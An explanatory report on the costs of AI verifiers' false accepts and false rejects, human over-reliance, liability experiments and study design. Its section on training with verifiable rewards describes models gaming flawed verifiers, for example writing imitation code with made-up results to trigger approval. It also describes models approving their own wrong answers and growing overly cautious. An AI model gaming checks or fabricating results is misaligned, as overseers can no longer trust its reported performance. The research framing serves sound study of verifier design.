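To minimise cost, a developer should set the AI's threshold according to the errors people make after seeing its verdicts. In the example, an endorsement raises people's acceptance of wrong candidates from 15 to 70 per cent and of correct ones from 50 to 95 per cent. Disputing a wrong candidate instead of endorsing it therefore saves 0.55 × 10, or 5.5, while disputing a correct one costs 0.45. The AI should endorse only when the odds of correctness, given its own evidence, exceed 5.5/0.45, or about 12. If its verdict were final, the odds would need to exceed 10, and if the developer cared only about accuracy, they would need to exceed 1.

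The following figures assume that the AI's sensitivity stays at a d′ of 1.81 and that people keep responding to each verdict as they do now.

| Operating point | Correct candidates endorsed | Wrong candidates endorsed | AI's own errors | Team's errors | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the AI's accuracy | 95.3% | 44.6% | 127 | 136 | 848 |
| Present | 90.0% | 30.0% | 140 | 139 | 706 |
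| Best for the team's cost | 61.2% | 6.4% | 323 | 217 | 550 |

Tuning the AI for its own accuracy makes the team slightly more accurate, but the team's errors do considerably more harm in total. The total harm is lowest with an AI that is wrong about nearly a third of candidates, almost always because it marks correct ones as wrong.

People would probably start responding differently to an AI that disputed so much. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) considers the person's cut-offs and the aid's threshold together, because the best setting for each depends on the other. In its example of a person watching for a signal, the best cut-off is about −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 without one, and changing the aid's threshold would change both. A developer can calculate the ideal combination, but would still need to test how real users respond at each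 setting.

Common ways of choosing a threshold imply a cost ratio even when nobody states one. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) tried 99 thresholds and kept the one with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on AI-made and human-made images. The paper notes that this weights the two rates equally, and that an authenticity service might want very few false accusations against human artists. For an AI whose verdict is final, maximising balanced accuracy minimises cost only if the cost ratio equals the odds that a candidate is correct. In the worked example, that ratio would be 4.

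Instructions to a language model can also move its threshold. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, written guidance on investment banking conventions made an AI grader judge criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. The share of its "unmet" verdicts that were right fell by 3.0 points, while the share of unmet criteria it caught rose by 2.4 points. F1, a score that combines the two shares, showed no detectable change. Whether the stricter grader is an improvement depends on the cost ratio, which F1 leaves out.

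### The cost of checking

The calculations so far treat the person's time as free. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include it. In their model, a right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the task without the AI costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a when working alone, they should take the AI's recommendation when its confidence is at least:

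a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

If β is 1, someone who is always right but spends half a unit of effort doing the work should accept any recommendation with a confidence of 75 per cent or more. Below that, the person does the work, so the AI's accuracy doesn't affect the result. A developer could therefore give up some accuracy on uncertain cases to gain accuracy on confident ones.

The argument is sound, but the experiments support it only weakly. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to maximise team utility on four real datasets, including hospital mortality and credit risk, and simulated users who follow the rule exactly. Expected utility, calculated from the models' own probabilities, rose in six of the eight cases, but utility calculated from the actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight. Their utility formula also applies the same penalty, β, to every wrong decision, so it cannot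 treat false accepts as worse than false rejects.

Because review has a cost, it is worthwhile only for a middle range of cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two AI thresholds. Cases above the upper one are accepted automatically, those below the lower one are rejected automatically, and a person reviews the rest. Suppose a false reject costs 1, a false accept costs 10 and a review by someone who is always right costs 0.5. Automatic acceptance then has a lower expected cost than review when the probability of correctness is above 95 per cent, and automatic rejection does when it is below 50 per cent. A less reliable reviewer would narrow the range. Muric and Minton's simulations also show regions where further review brings almost no benefit.

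### Costs in medicine, software and banking

In radiology, the two errors often harm different people. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a UK review in which almost a third of medicolegal claims over 11 years named radiology as the speciality primarily at fault. Most of those claims alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour, which is a false accept. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird of Brown University points out that a needless recall exposes the patient to anxiety, discomfort and further tests, and adds to the cost of healthcare. None of this work gives a ratio between the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of a needless recall, and records of claims could not supply one because they cover only the harms that someone sued over.

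OpenAI has published a formula for its automated code reviewer, though without values for the costs. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the value of reporting a possible bug is:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug would waste ten hours, checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes a further half-hour. A comment would then be worth making even if it had only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless tuned the reviewer to make few false alarms, accepting that it would miss more bugs, because developers bypass a noisy tool. False alarms therefore also lead developers to miss some real bugs that the tool would have caught later. If that loss is large, the 10 per cent threshold is far too low.

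Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between false alarms and missed faults an opinionated guess, and they let teams change it through written instructions. Developers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. The other 47.3 per cent may include correct comments that developers ignored, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The researchers also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. A reviewer tuned to comment less leaves more faulty code without comments, so this tuning is safe only if developers keep checking the code themselves.

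A single false accept can be very expensive for a bank. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) describes unauthorised trading that lost the Swiss bank UBS over $2 billion in 2011, after the bank failed to act on a warning from its internal risk systems. The chief executive and both heads of the equities team resigned. But fraud-detection systems raise so many false alarms that acting on every one would also be costly. Bank staff also consider their own reputation and their supervisors' trust when they decide whether to act, so they may weigh the two errors differently than the bank would.

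### When the verdict trains a model

Developers also use automatic verdicts to train language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model produces several answers to a problem, a program or another model checks them, and training makes the approved answers more likely. No person reviews each verdict. A false accept reinforces a wrong answer, and a false reject leaves a correct answer unrewarded.

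If the verifier's errors are random, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to:

J = 1 − share of wrong outputs accepted − share of correct outputs rejected

The AI in the worked example would have a J of 1 − 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.60. A percentage point of either error lowers J by the same amount, but the two errors may not do equal harm. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which false accepts did more harm on programming tasks. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 when the verifier made no errors.

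The gap can be much larger when a model can learn what triggers an error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When the accepted word was "python", a model learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report its final accuracy as 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after training with a perfect verifier.

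The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that false accepts that were very rare at first could still cause a collapse, because training made the trigger more common. A fixed penalty for each false accept would not account for this, since an early one makes later ones more likely.

Verifiers' naturally occurring errors may do less damage than deliberately planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tests that let some wrong programs through with training on stricter tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in another study,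 repairing naturally occurring false rejects raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The studies used different tasks, so these figures don't measure the relative harm of the two errors, but they count against a general rule that false accepts are worse in training.

Some training methods treat the two errors separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the rate of each error and correct the rewards accordingly. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses verifiers that are nearly always right when they reject an answer but often wrong when they accept one. It uses rejected answers as trusted counterexamples and treats accepted ones as unlabelled.

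Trębacz and colleagues would set the threshold to tolerate false rejects in training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more, and to avoid them in a code review tool for developers. They warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become overly cautious, so false rejects can do harm in training too.

### How an AI's verdict changes legal liability

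The threshold rule above uses the same cost ratio whether the AI endorses or disputes an output. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the AI's verdict changes this ratio for a clinician who may be sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and AI was not mentioned, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient. The figure was 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

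The fall from 56 to 50 per cent could be chance, but the rise to 75 is substantial. Suppose a checker has a cost ratio of 10 without AI, and the cost of a false accept varies in proportion to these percentages. The ratio becomes 8.9 after an endorsement and 13.4 after a dispute. With the odds from the worked example, the evidence needed to accept falls from 0.83 to 0.74 after an endorsement and rises from 17.5 to 23.4 after a dispute. Both changes push the checker towards the AI's verdict, so wrong endorsements would lead to more false accepts and wrong disputes to more false rejects. The percentages measure verdicts rather than damages, so only the direction of the change applies to real cases.

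When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. This makes it even safer for the radiologist to agree with the AI when it is wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, argues that people who know an AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

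The radiologist's workflow also affected jurors' judgements. In a second experiment by the group, which Penn State reported in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag. Reading the scan twice gives some legal protection, but it takes more time and did not prevent the error in this scenario. Baird argues that fear of contradicting an AI encourages radiologists to order unnecessary follow-up, which patients and the health system pay for.

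These experiments cover only missed diagnoses, so they don't measure legal liability for a false reject. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) covers both errors in a chemotherapy case. In the experiment, 2,000 US adults each received one of four stories in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard treatment, a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts carry more weight than lay opinion.

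When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the physician's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the physician accepted the advice and 4.74 if they rejected it. The 248 German physicians gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. Part of the penalty for rejecting standard advice probably comes from departing from standard care, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of overriding an AI. Still, participants judged doctors more harshly for overriding the AI both in the brain-bleed case, where overriding it led to a false accept, and in the standard-dose case, where it led to a false reject.

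## Experimental designs that separate the two errors

To measure how much a wrong AI verdict increases each type of error, an experimenter needs judgments of the same outputs with a correct verdict, with a wrong verdict and with no verdict.

### Crossing and rotating the verdicts

Suppose an experimenter prepares 48 candidate outputs, 24 correct and 24 wrong. Each can appear with an endorsement, a dispute or no verdict, which makes six combinations of correctness and advice. Judging an output once could influence how a participant judges it again, so the experimenter divides the participants into three groups and shows each group the same output under a different one of the three advice conditions.

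| Items | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1–8 | Endorsed | Disputed | No verdict |
| Correct, 9–16 | Disputed | No verdict | Endorsed |
| Correct, 17–24 | No verdict | Endorsed | Disputed |
| Wrong, 25–32 | Endorsed | Disputed | No verdict |
| Wrong, 33–40 | Disputed | No verdict | Endorsed |
| Wrong, 41–48 | No verdict | Endorsed | Disputed |

Each participant judges all 48 items, eight in each cell. Ninety participants, 30 in each group, give 720 judgments per cell, and 30 people judge each item under each verdict. The AI-induced rise in false accepts is the acceptance rate for endorsed wrong items minus the rate for wrong items with no verdict. The AI-induced rise in false rejects is the rejection rate for disputed correct items minus the rate for correct items with no verdict. Both rates in each subtraction come from the same 24 items, so an unusually hard item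 raises both and its effect cancels out.

The trials with no verdict need a label such as "no AI check available". Otherwise participants may take the missing verdict as an endorsement, as mammogram readers can when no prompt appears. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician reviewed four randomly chosen cases and received AI advice on all but one, also chosen at random, so the researchers had unaided decisions from the same clinicians. Someone who has just used an AI may still decide differently from someone who never has, so a separate group that never sees the AI is a useful check.

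### Fillers that make the AI accurate

In the 48-item design, the AI is right on only 16 of the 32 trials with a verdict. It is as likely to endorse a wrong item as a correct one, so a participant who notices this has no reason to consider its endorsements. Adding 48 filler items, all with right verdicts, raises the AI's accuracy to 64 out of 80, or 80 per cent.

Half the filler outputs should be correct and half wrong, so that the AI's endorsements and disputes are each right 80 per cent of the time. If all the fillers were correct, the AI's overall accuracy would still be 80 per cent, but its endorsements would be right 87.5 per cent of the time and its disputes only 50 per cent. Participants could learn to trust endorsements and ignore disputes. The experiment might then find that wrong endorsements do more harm than wrong disputes only because of the fillers.

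Fillers double the length of the session and require 4,320 judgments in total from the 90 participants. For quick tasks, they add little time. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), people took about 6 to 13 seconds per item to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, so 48 fillers would add 5 to 10 minutes. Fact-checking is much slower. In the main round of assisted experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, so 48 fillers would take them more than three hours.

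Tired participants may check less and follow the AI more, so a long session could increase the AI-induced errors. Shuffling the items spreads fatigue evenly over the six cells, but the effects may still be larger than in a short session. The experimenter could instead recruit 180 people and give each 24 test items and 24 fillers, which would halve the session length while keeping the same total number of judgments and 720 per cell.

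### What simpler designs cannot show

An experiment needs a group that works without AI to measure how many errors the AI causes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that varied whether the AI's verdict was correct, how certain the AI was and what kind of explanation it gave. Even participants who received no explanation saw the verdict and the certainty, so the design can compare explanations but can't show how many mistakes people would have made alone. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so someone who declined the prediction had not necessarily judged it wrong.

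Even a study with an unaided group must take its baseline from the items that the AI misjudged, since people often find those hard too. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right on 71.3 per cent of the sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it misjudged. The gap was larger in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which recruited participants through the website Prolific. Among participants who saw the AI's label, the error rate was 62 percentage points higher where the AI was wrong than where it was right. Among Prolific participants without the AI, it was 31 points higher on the same kinds of items, so half of the apparent effect of wrong advice was present without any advice.

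Chen and colleagues also pooled the two directions of error. Each set of 20 items included three correct responses that the AI called incorrect and one incorrect response that it called correct, so false rejects dominate their over-reliance figure. But the precision and recall they report for GPT-4 imply that the model itself wrongly endorsed about 18 of 216 responses and wrongly disputed about 7. The pooled figure could therefore be a poor guide to over-reliance on the same model in use, even if people responded to each kind of wrong verdict exactly as they did in the experiment.

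If the AI always proposes the answer, an experiment can't test how people respond when an AI wrongly disputes a right answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants could reject a right answer, but never because an AI had disputed it. To test how people respond to disputes, an experimenter can present the answer as someone else's work and have the AI check it.

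An experiment with only wrong answers would reward people for rejecting everything. Someone who did so would make no false accepts, and the data would not show that they also reject every correct output. Palod and colleagues' measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, has the same weakness even when the experiment includes right answers. They point out that someone who rejects everything would do best on it, though strictly that person would have no score, because the measure divides by the number of answers accepted.

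### Planted and natural errors

The crossed design depends on planted errors, since a real AI normally gives one verdict per item. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used sham AI results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. One of the researchers chose the sham results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. If the candidate is "no follow-up is needed", eight of these were wrong disputes and four were wrong endorsements. The same 12 X-rays had wrong results for every radiologist, but each radiologist also read them without AI.

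Planted errors work only if participants believe the AI is real. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists they were evaluating several AI systems, and had to exclude one of the six, who doubted the story. A planted error can also be unlike any mistake a real system would make. If the AI marks an obviously correct program as wrong, participants will ignore it, and the experiment will underestimate the harm done by realistic false alarms. If the AI's verdicts come with reasons, the experimenter must also supply reasons for the wrong verdict, and the result will depend on how persuasive those reasons are.

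Jain and colleagues' fact-checker suggests a way around this. It sampled its model 50 times for each sentence and reported the majority verdict. A minority sample would provide the opposite verdict with the model's own reasoning. This would work only on sentences where the samples disagreed, which are also the ones where the AI is least certain. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used advice generated in advance with GPT-4o and drawn at random for each question, so participants received different mixtures of good and bad advice. However, their tasks were law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, not judgments of someone else's answer.

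Natural errors are better for estimating how many mistakes people will make with a particular system, because its users will face errors on the items it actually gets wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used an actual AI and seven a simulated one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI, with errors that range from misinformation injected into a chatbot's replies to a medical assistant's own mistakes. Only one has signal-detection sensitivity and response bias as its listed outcome. Most measured reliance without measuring whether participants had doubted the answer or tried to check it. Logging which sources participants open would help to separate false accepts by people who checked and missed the flaw from those by people who never checked.

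### Advice at once or after a first judgment

In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a sequential procedure, in which people answer before they see the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, so at least two must have done both. Guo and colleagues favour collecting a first judgment because researchers can then compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the person's judgment and the AI's. Researchers can also see who changed their answer after seeing the advice.

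*To Rely or Not to Rely?* argues that showing advice alongside the question can produce artificially high over-reliance, because participants have less reason to engage with the task. Whether the rate is artificial depends on the setting the experiment represents. A programmer who opens a proposed change and sees the AI's verdict at the top of the page hasn't made a first judgment either. The higher rate would be realistic for that programmer, and committing to an answer first could change how they use the verdict.

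*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) gave advice only when it contradicted the participant's first decision. The study left out matching advice as redundant because none of the ten students in a preliminary study had changed a decision after receiving it. Participants learned that any advice meant disagreement. This design saves time, but it cannot show whether a wrong endorsement stops people from rechecking an output they accepted too quickly.

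The crossed design doesn't require people to make a first judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, because the trials without a verdict provide the baseline. Experimenters can add the timing of the verdict as a separate factor. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared prompts that appeared with the image and prompts that appeared after people had searched it, using both correct and incorrect prompts.

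### The same people or different people

When the same people work with and without AI, differences in their skill cancel out, but the order of the sessions can distort the comparison. Bernstein and colleagues always held the session without AI first. Readers who improve with practice would make fewer errors in the later sessions with AI, which would hide some of the harm from wrong AI verdicts. Practice can have a large effect. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent between the first and third rounds. They ran a new unaided group in each round and launched the assisted and unaided experiments together, so they did not compare later assisted raters with earlier, less practised unaided raters.

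Assigning different people to each condition prevents trust or suspicion from carrying over from one condition to another. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used separate groups for this reason, since people adjust their trust after seeing how an adviser performs. But differences between people add noise. With 157 participants, that experiment had just under an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

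In the crossed design, each person sees both right and wrong verdicts, so one wrong verdict may affect how they treat the next. Randomising the order stops this from systematically biasing one condition. Features of the display, such as whether the AI gives reasons, are better compared between groups, because people who have seen reasons may keep looking for them when the AI gives none.

### Rare errors, feedback and early experience

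Half of the items in the worked design are wrong, which makes counting easier but is unlike most workplaces. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, where about 1 per cent of all cases had cancer. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers, compared with 30 per cent missed in the clinic. If the candidate is "this scan is normal", a missed cancer is a false accept, so false accepts were two and a half times as common when cancer was rare. The false-reject rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

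The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but *The message matters* cites a long series of laboratory experiments in which people also missed targets more often as targets became rarer. An experiment with half of its outputs wrong will therefore probably understate false accepts in ordinary work, and may overstate false rejects. But if wrong outputs are made rarer, a larger share of the AI's disputes will be wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. The experimenter can therefore hold either the AI's error rates or the reliability of its verdicts constant while changing prevalence, but not both.

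Participants learn about the task, the AI and the prevalence of wrong outputs from the same feedback. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separated some of these lessons by giving people the true answers in one phase and the AI's predictions in the next, then testing them without feedback. An earlier experiment by the same group showed both together after every training trial. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave feedback during 10 training trials and none during 10 test trials. At work, checkers often get feedback on false accepts but not on false rejects, because a faulty program that someone accepts may crash, while a good program that someone rejects may never run. Giving the right answer after every trial provides feedback on both errors.

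People's early experience of the AI also affects how much they rely on it. Chen and colleagues made its first five verdicts correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it, which probably increased the influence of later wrong verdicts. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. The more failures people saw, the less they would pay to use the AI afterwards. A short practice block in which the AI is right 80 per cent of the time would give everyone in the crossed design the same accurate first impression.

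### Bonuses that set the cost ratio

A bonus sets the cost of each error for participants, whether or not the researchers intended it to. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. It found that 52 used bonuses, most often for accuracy, and eight didn't mention payment. Palod and colleagues, for example, paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, so rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one each forfeited 25 cents, a cost ratio of 1.

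Adding a penalty does not necessarily make one error cost more than the other. One scheme in Kaur and colleagues' review paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for an incorrect one, so either error cost 7 cents. To represent work in which a false accept does ten times as much harm as a false reject, an experimenter could deduct 50 cents for a false accept and 5 cents for a false reject. People would then do best to accept advice only when they were at least 91 per cent sure it was right, rather than 50 per cent. The cut-off people use in an experiment that pays for accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the one they would use at work.

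Some bonuses give people little reason to check. Another scheme in the review paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65 per cent. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, a participant could usually earn the bonus by copying every verdict. Under a flat fee, neither error reduces a participant's pay, and copying the AI is quicker than checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models over-reliance as a response to such incentives and tests the model in an experiment.

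### How precise the rates are

Wrong verdicts are usually a small part of an experiment, so the rates that matter most can rest on very few judgments. Six readers who each see four planted errors give 24 readings. If they go wrong on half of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points

AI-induced error is the difference between two error rates. If each rate is near 50 per cent and comes from 24 independent readings, the difference has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Testing whether one kind of wrong verdict induces more error than the other means comparing two such differences, which raises the margin to about 40 points.

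Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists and four wrong endorsements, which left only 20 readings per session after the exclusion. In one AI condition, they estimated a false-accept rate of 33.0 per cent, with an interval from 21.5 to 46.9. Twenty independent readings would give an interval of roughly 17 to 55, so the narrower one depends on the assumptions of their statistical model.

Judgments are not independent, because some people accept more than others and some items fool nearly everyone. If a is the share of the variation that comes from people and b the share that comes from items, the margin for one cell of the crossed design is about:

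1.96 × √{p(1 − p) × [a ÷ people + b ÷ items + (1 − a − b) ÷ judgments]}

With 90 people, 24 items, 720 judgments and a rate p of 50 per cent, the margin would be 3.7 points if a and b were both zero, and 7.8 points if each were 0.1. Recruiting ten times as many people would reduce the 7.8-point margin only to 6.5 points, because there would still be 24 items. Doubling the pool to 48 wrong and 48 correct items, with each person still judging 48 in total, would reduce it to 6.4 points.

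Rotation puts the same people and items on both sides of each subtraction, so their overall tendencies cancel. The margin for AI-induced error in this example is then about 4.6 points if verdicts affect all people and items equally, which they almost certainly don't. If a wrong endorsement misleads people on only four of the 24 items, the average may be very different for another set of items.

A *mixed-effects model* takes this into account by treating both the people and the items as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers once had to analyze participants and items separately, but can now include both in one model. A *random intercept* lets each person or item have its own overall acceptance rate, and a *random slope* lets the effect of the verdict differ between people or items. For the crossed design, the model should predict acceptance from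 whether the item is correct, which verdict it carries and the combination of the two, with random intercepts and slopes for both people and items. Without the combination, the verdict's estimated effect would have to be the same for correct and wrong items.

The number of items also limits an experiment's power to detect an effect. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. This is more than twice the 720 in the worked example, although the recommendation is for reaction-time experiments and isn't a rule for accept-or-reject decisions. When raters complete different numbers of tasks, the fastest can dominate the results. Jain and colleagues prevented this in their main assisted round by analysing only each rater's first 42 tasks.

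### Checklist for a published study

1. Could the AI both endorse wrong outputs and dispute correct ones? If it only proposed answers, the study cannot measure AI-induced false rejects.
2. Do the results separate false accepts from false rejects? If they report only "AI wrong", find out how many wrong verdicts of each kind participants saw.
3. Did comparable people judge the same items without AI? If the same people did both, check which came first.
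4. Did the researchers plant the wrong verdicts or use the AI's own? For natural errors, the baseline should come from the items the AI misjudged.
5. How often were the endorsements right, and how often the disputes? Look also for what participants heard about the AI's accuracy and whether its early verdicts were unusually good.
6. What share of the outputs was wrong? A share near half probably means that false accepts would be more common in ordinary work.
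7. Did people see the verdict at once or after a first judgment, and does that match the setting to which the researchers apply the result?
8. What did each error cost the participants? A bonus for accuracy makes the two errors equally costly.
9. How many people judged how many items with a wrong verdict of each kind? The total number of trials can be large while these numbers are tiny.
10. Does the analysis allow for differences between items as well as between people? If not, the margins of error are probably too narrow for conclusions about new outputs.

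## How AI verifiers themselves err

AI checkers with the same accuracy can differ in whether they mostly endorse incorrect answers or dispute correct ones. Suppose three checkers each misjudge 140 of the 1,000 candidates in the worked example, and people respond to each verdict at the same rates as before.

| Checker | Wrong candidates endorsed | Correct candidates disputed | False accepts | False rejects | Cost if a false accept costs 10 |
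|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 120 | 20 | 96 | 49 | 1,009 |
| Original | 60 | 80 | 63 | 76 | 706 |
| Strict | 20 | 120 | 41 | 94 | 504 |

All three checkers are 86 per cent accurate, but people make more than twice as many false accepts with the lenient checker as with the strict one, and their errors cost twice as much in total. Real users might also learn to discount a checker that disputes many correct outputs, which would change these totals. Tests have found both lenient and strict AI verifiers, and a single system can become more lenient or more strict depending on the model behind it, the task and the prompt.

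### Models that approve their own answers

*Verification Mirage* tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images. After a model answered a question, the researchers gave it the image, the question and its answer in a fresh session and asked whether the answer was correct. Averaged over five datasets, the models accepted about 73 per cent of their wrong answers. The paper's balanced-accuracy figures imply that they rejected only about 16 per cent of their right ones.

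The adjusted odds of a verifier error were 56.2 times as high when the answer was wrong (95 per cent interval 51.1 to 61.9). On the simple averages, errors were about four and a half times as common on wrong answers, and the odds were about 14 times as high. The ratio of odds is larger because odds grow much faster than probabilities as errors become frequent. The adjusted ratio is probably larger still because it compares answers within the same model and dataset.

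The models' initial answers were right only about 41 per cent of the time, so wrong endorsements outnumbered wrong disputes by roughly six to one. The verifiers' verdicts were right about half the time. If 95 per cent of the answers had been right and the two error rates had stayed the same, the verifiers' accuracy would have been 81 per cent, but they would still have endorsed 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

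A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to check the answer. When researchers hid the original answer, had the model solve the problem again and compared the two results, endorsements of wrong answers rose to about 90 per cent, because the model often repeated its mistake. A matching second answer from the same model is therefore weak evidence that the first was right.

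The paper also proposes a more demanding procedure, in which the model contrasts its answer with a rival and names a visible feature that would separate them. It then looks for that feature with both answers hidden, and a final step matches the observation to one of them. This cut wrong endorsements from 73 to 40 per cent, but the reported averages imply that wrong disputes rose from 16 to 38 per cent. In signal detection terms, the verifiers became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.38 to 0.57), but the larger change was that they stopped leaning towards endorsement (c moved from about −0.80 to almost zero).

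Wrong endorsements also interfere with automatic correction. When models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent. The models wrongly endorsed nearly 88 per cent of the initially wrong answers at some point during the process. With the new procedure, accuracy stayed at about 41 per cent, so better checking prevented the decline but produced no real gain.

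These figures come from fairly small models working on difficult images, so they shouldn't be applied to AI verifiers in general. In a smaller comparison, five models endorsed wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones.

### False alarms when failures are rare

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem at MagicSchool AI, a company that makes lesson-planning tools and chatbots for schools. Its evaluators are language models that check the products' responses after they are given, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. If we treat "this response is free of that failure" as the candidate, a flag is a dispute. Analysts read the flags and decide whether the product needs to change.

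On 2,482 synthetic test cases, 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were right, a precision of 0.6 per cent. The evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts, and fewer than 8 per cent of these were false flags. Nearly every flag was false because real failures were so rare. The same thing happened in production, where the company had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations and it did not find the reported problem in 94 per cent of them.

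The team ran most of the evaluators several times on each response, up to five, and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It also chose a judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear failures would count. The evaluators then raised 88 flags, of which 43 were right, a precision of 48.9 per cent. Wrong flags fell from 3,978 to 45.

A more lenient checker would normally catch fewer real failures as well, but the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. This suggests the evaluators became better at telling good responses from bad ones, though two things weaken the evidence. Rohlfs and colleagues judged the earlier flags with a mix of fixed rules and human assessment, and judged all the later ones by hand. They also adjusted the evaluators on the same cases they used to report the results. The new versions caught all 570 severe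 failures in a separate synthetic set, but the team did not measure how many moderate failures the evaluators miss. Requiring every run to agree makes such misses more likely.

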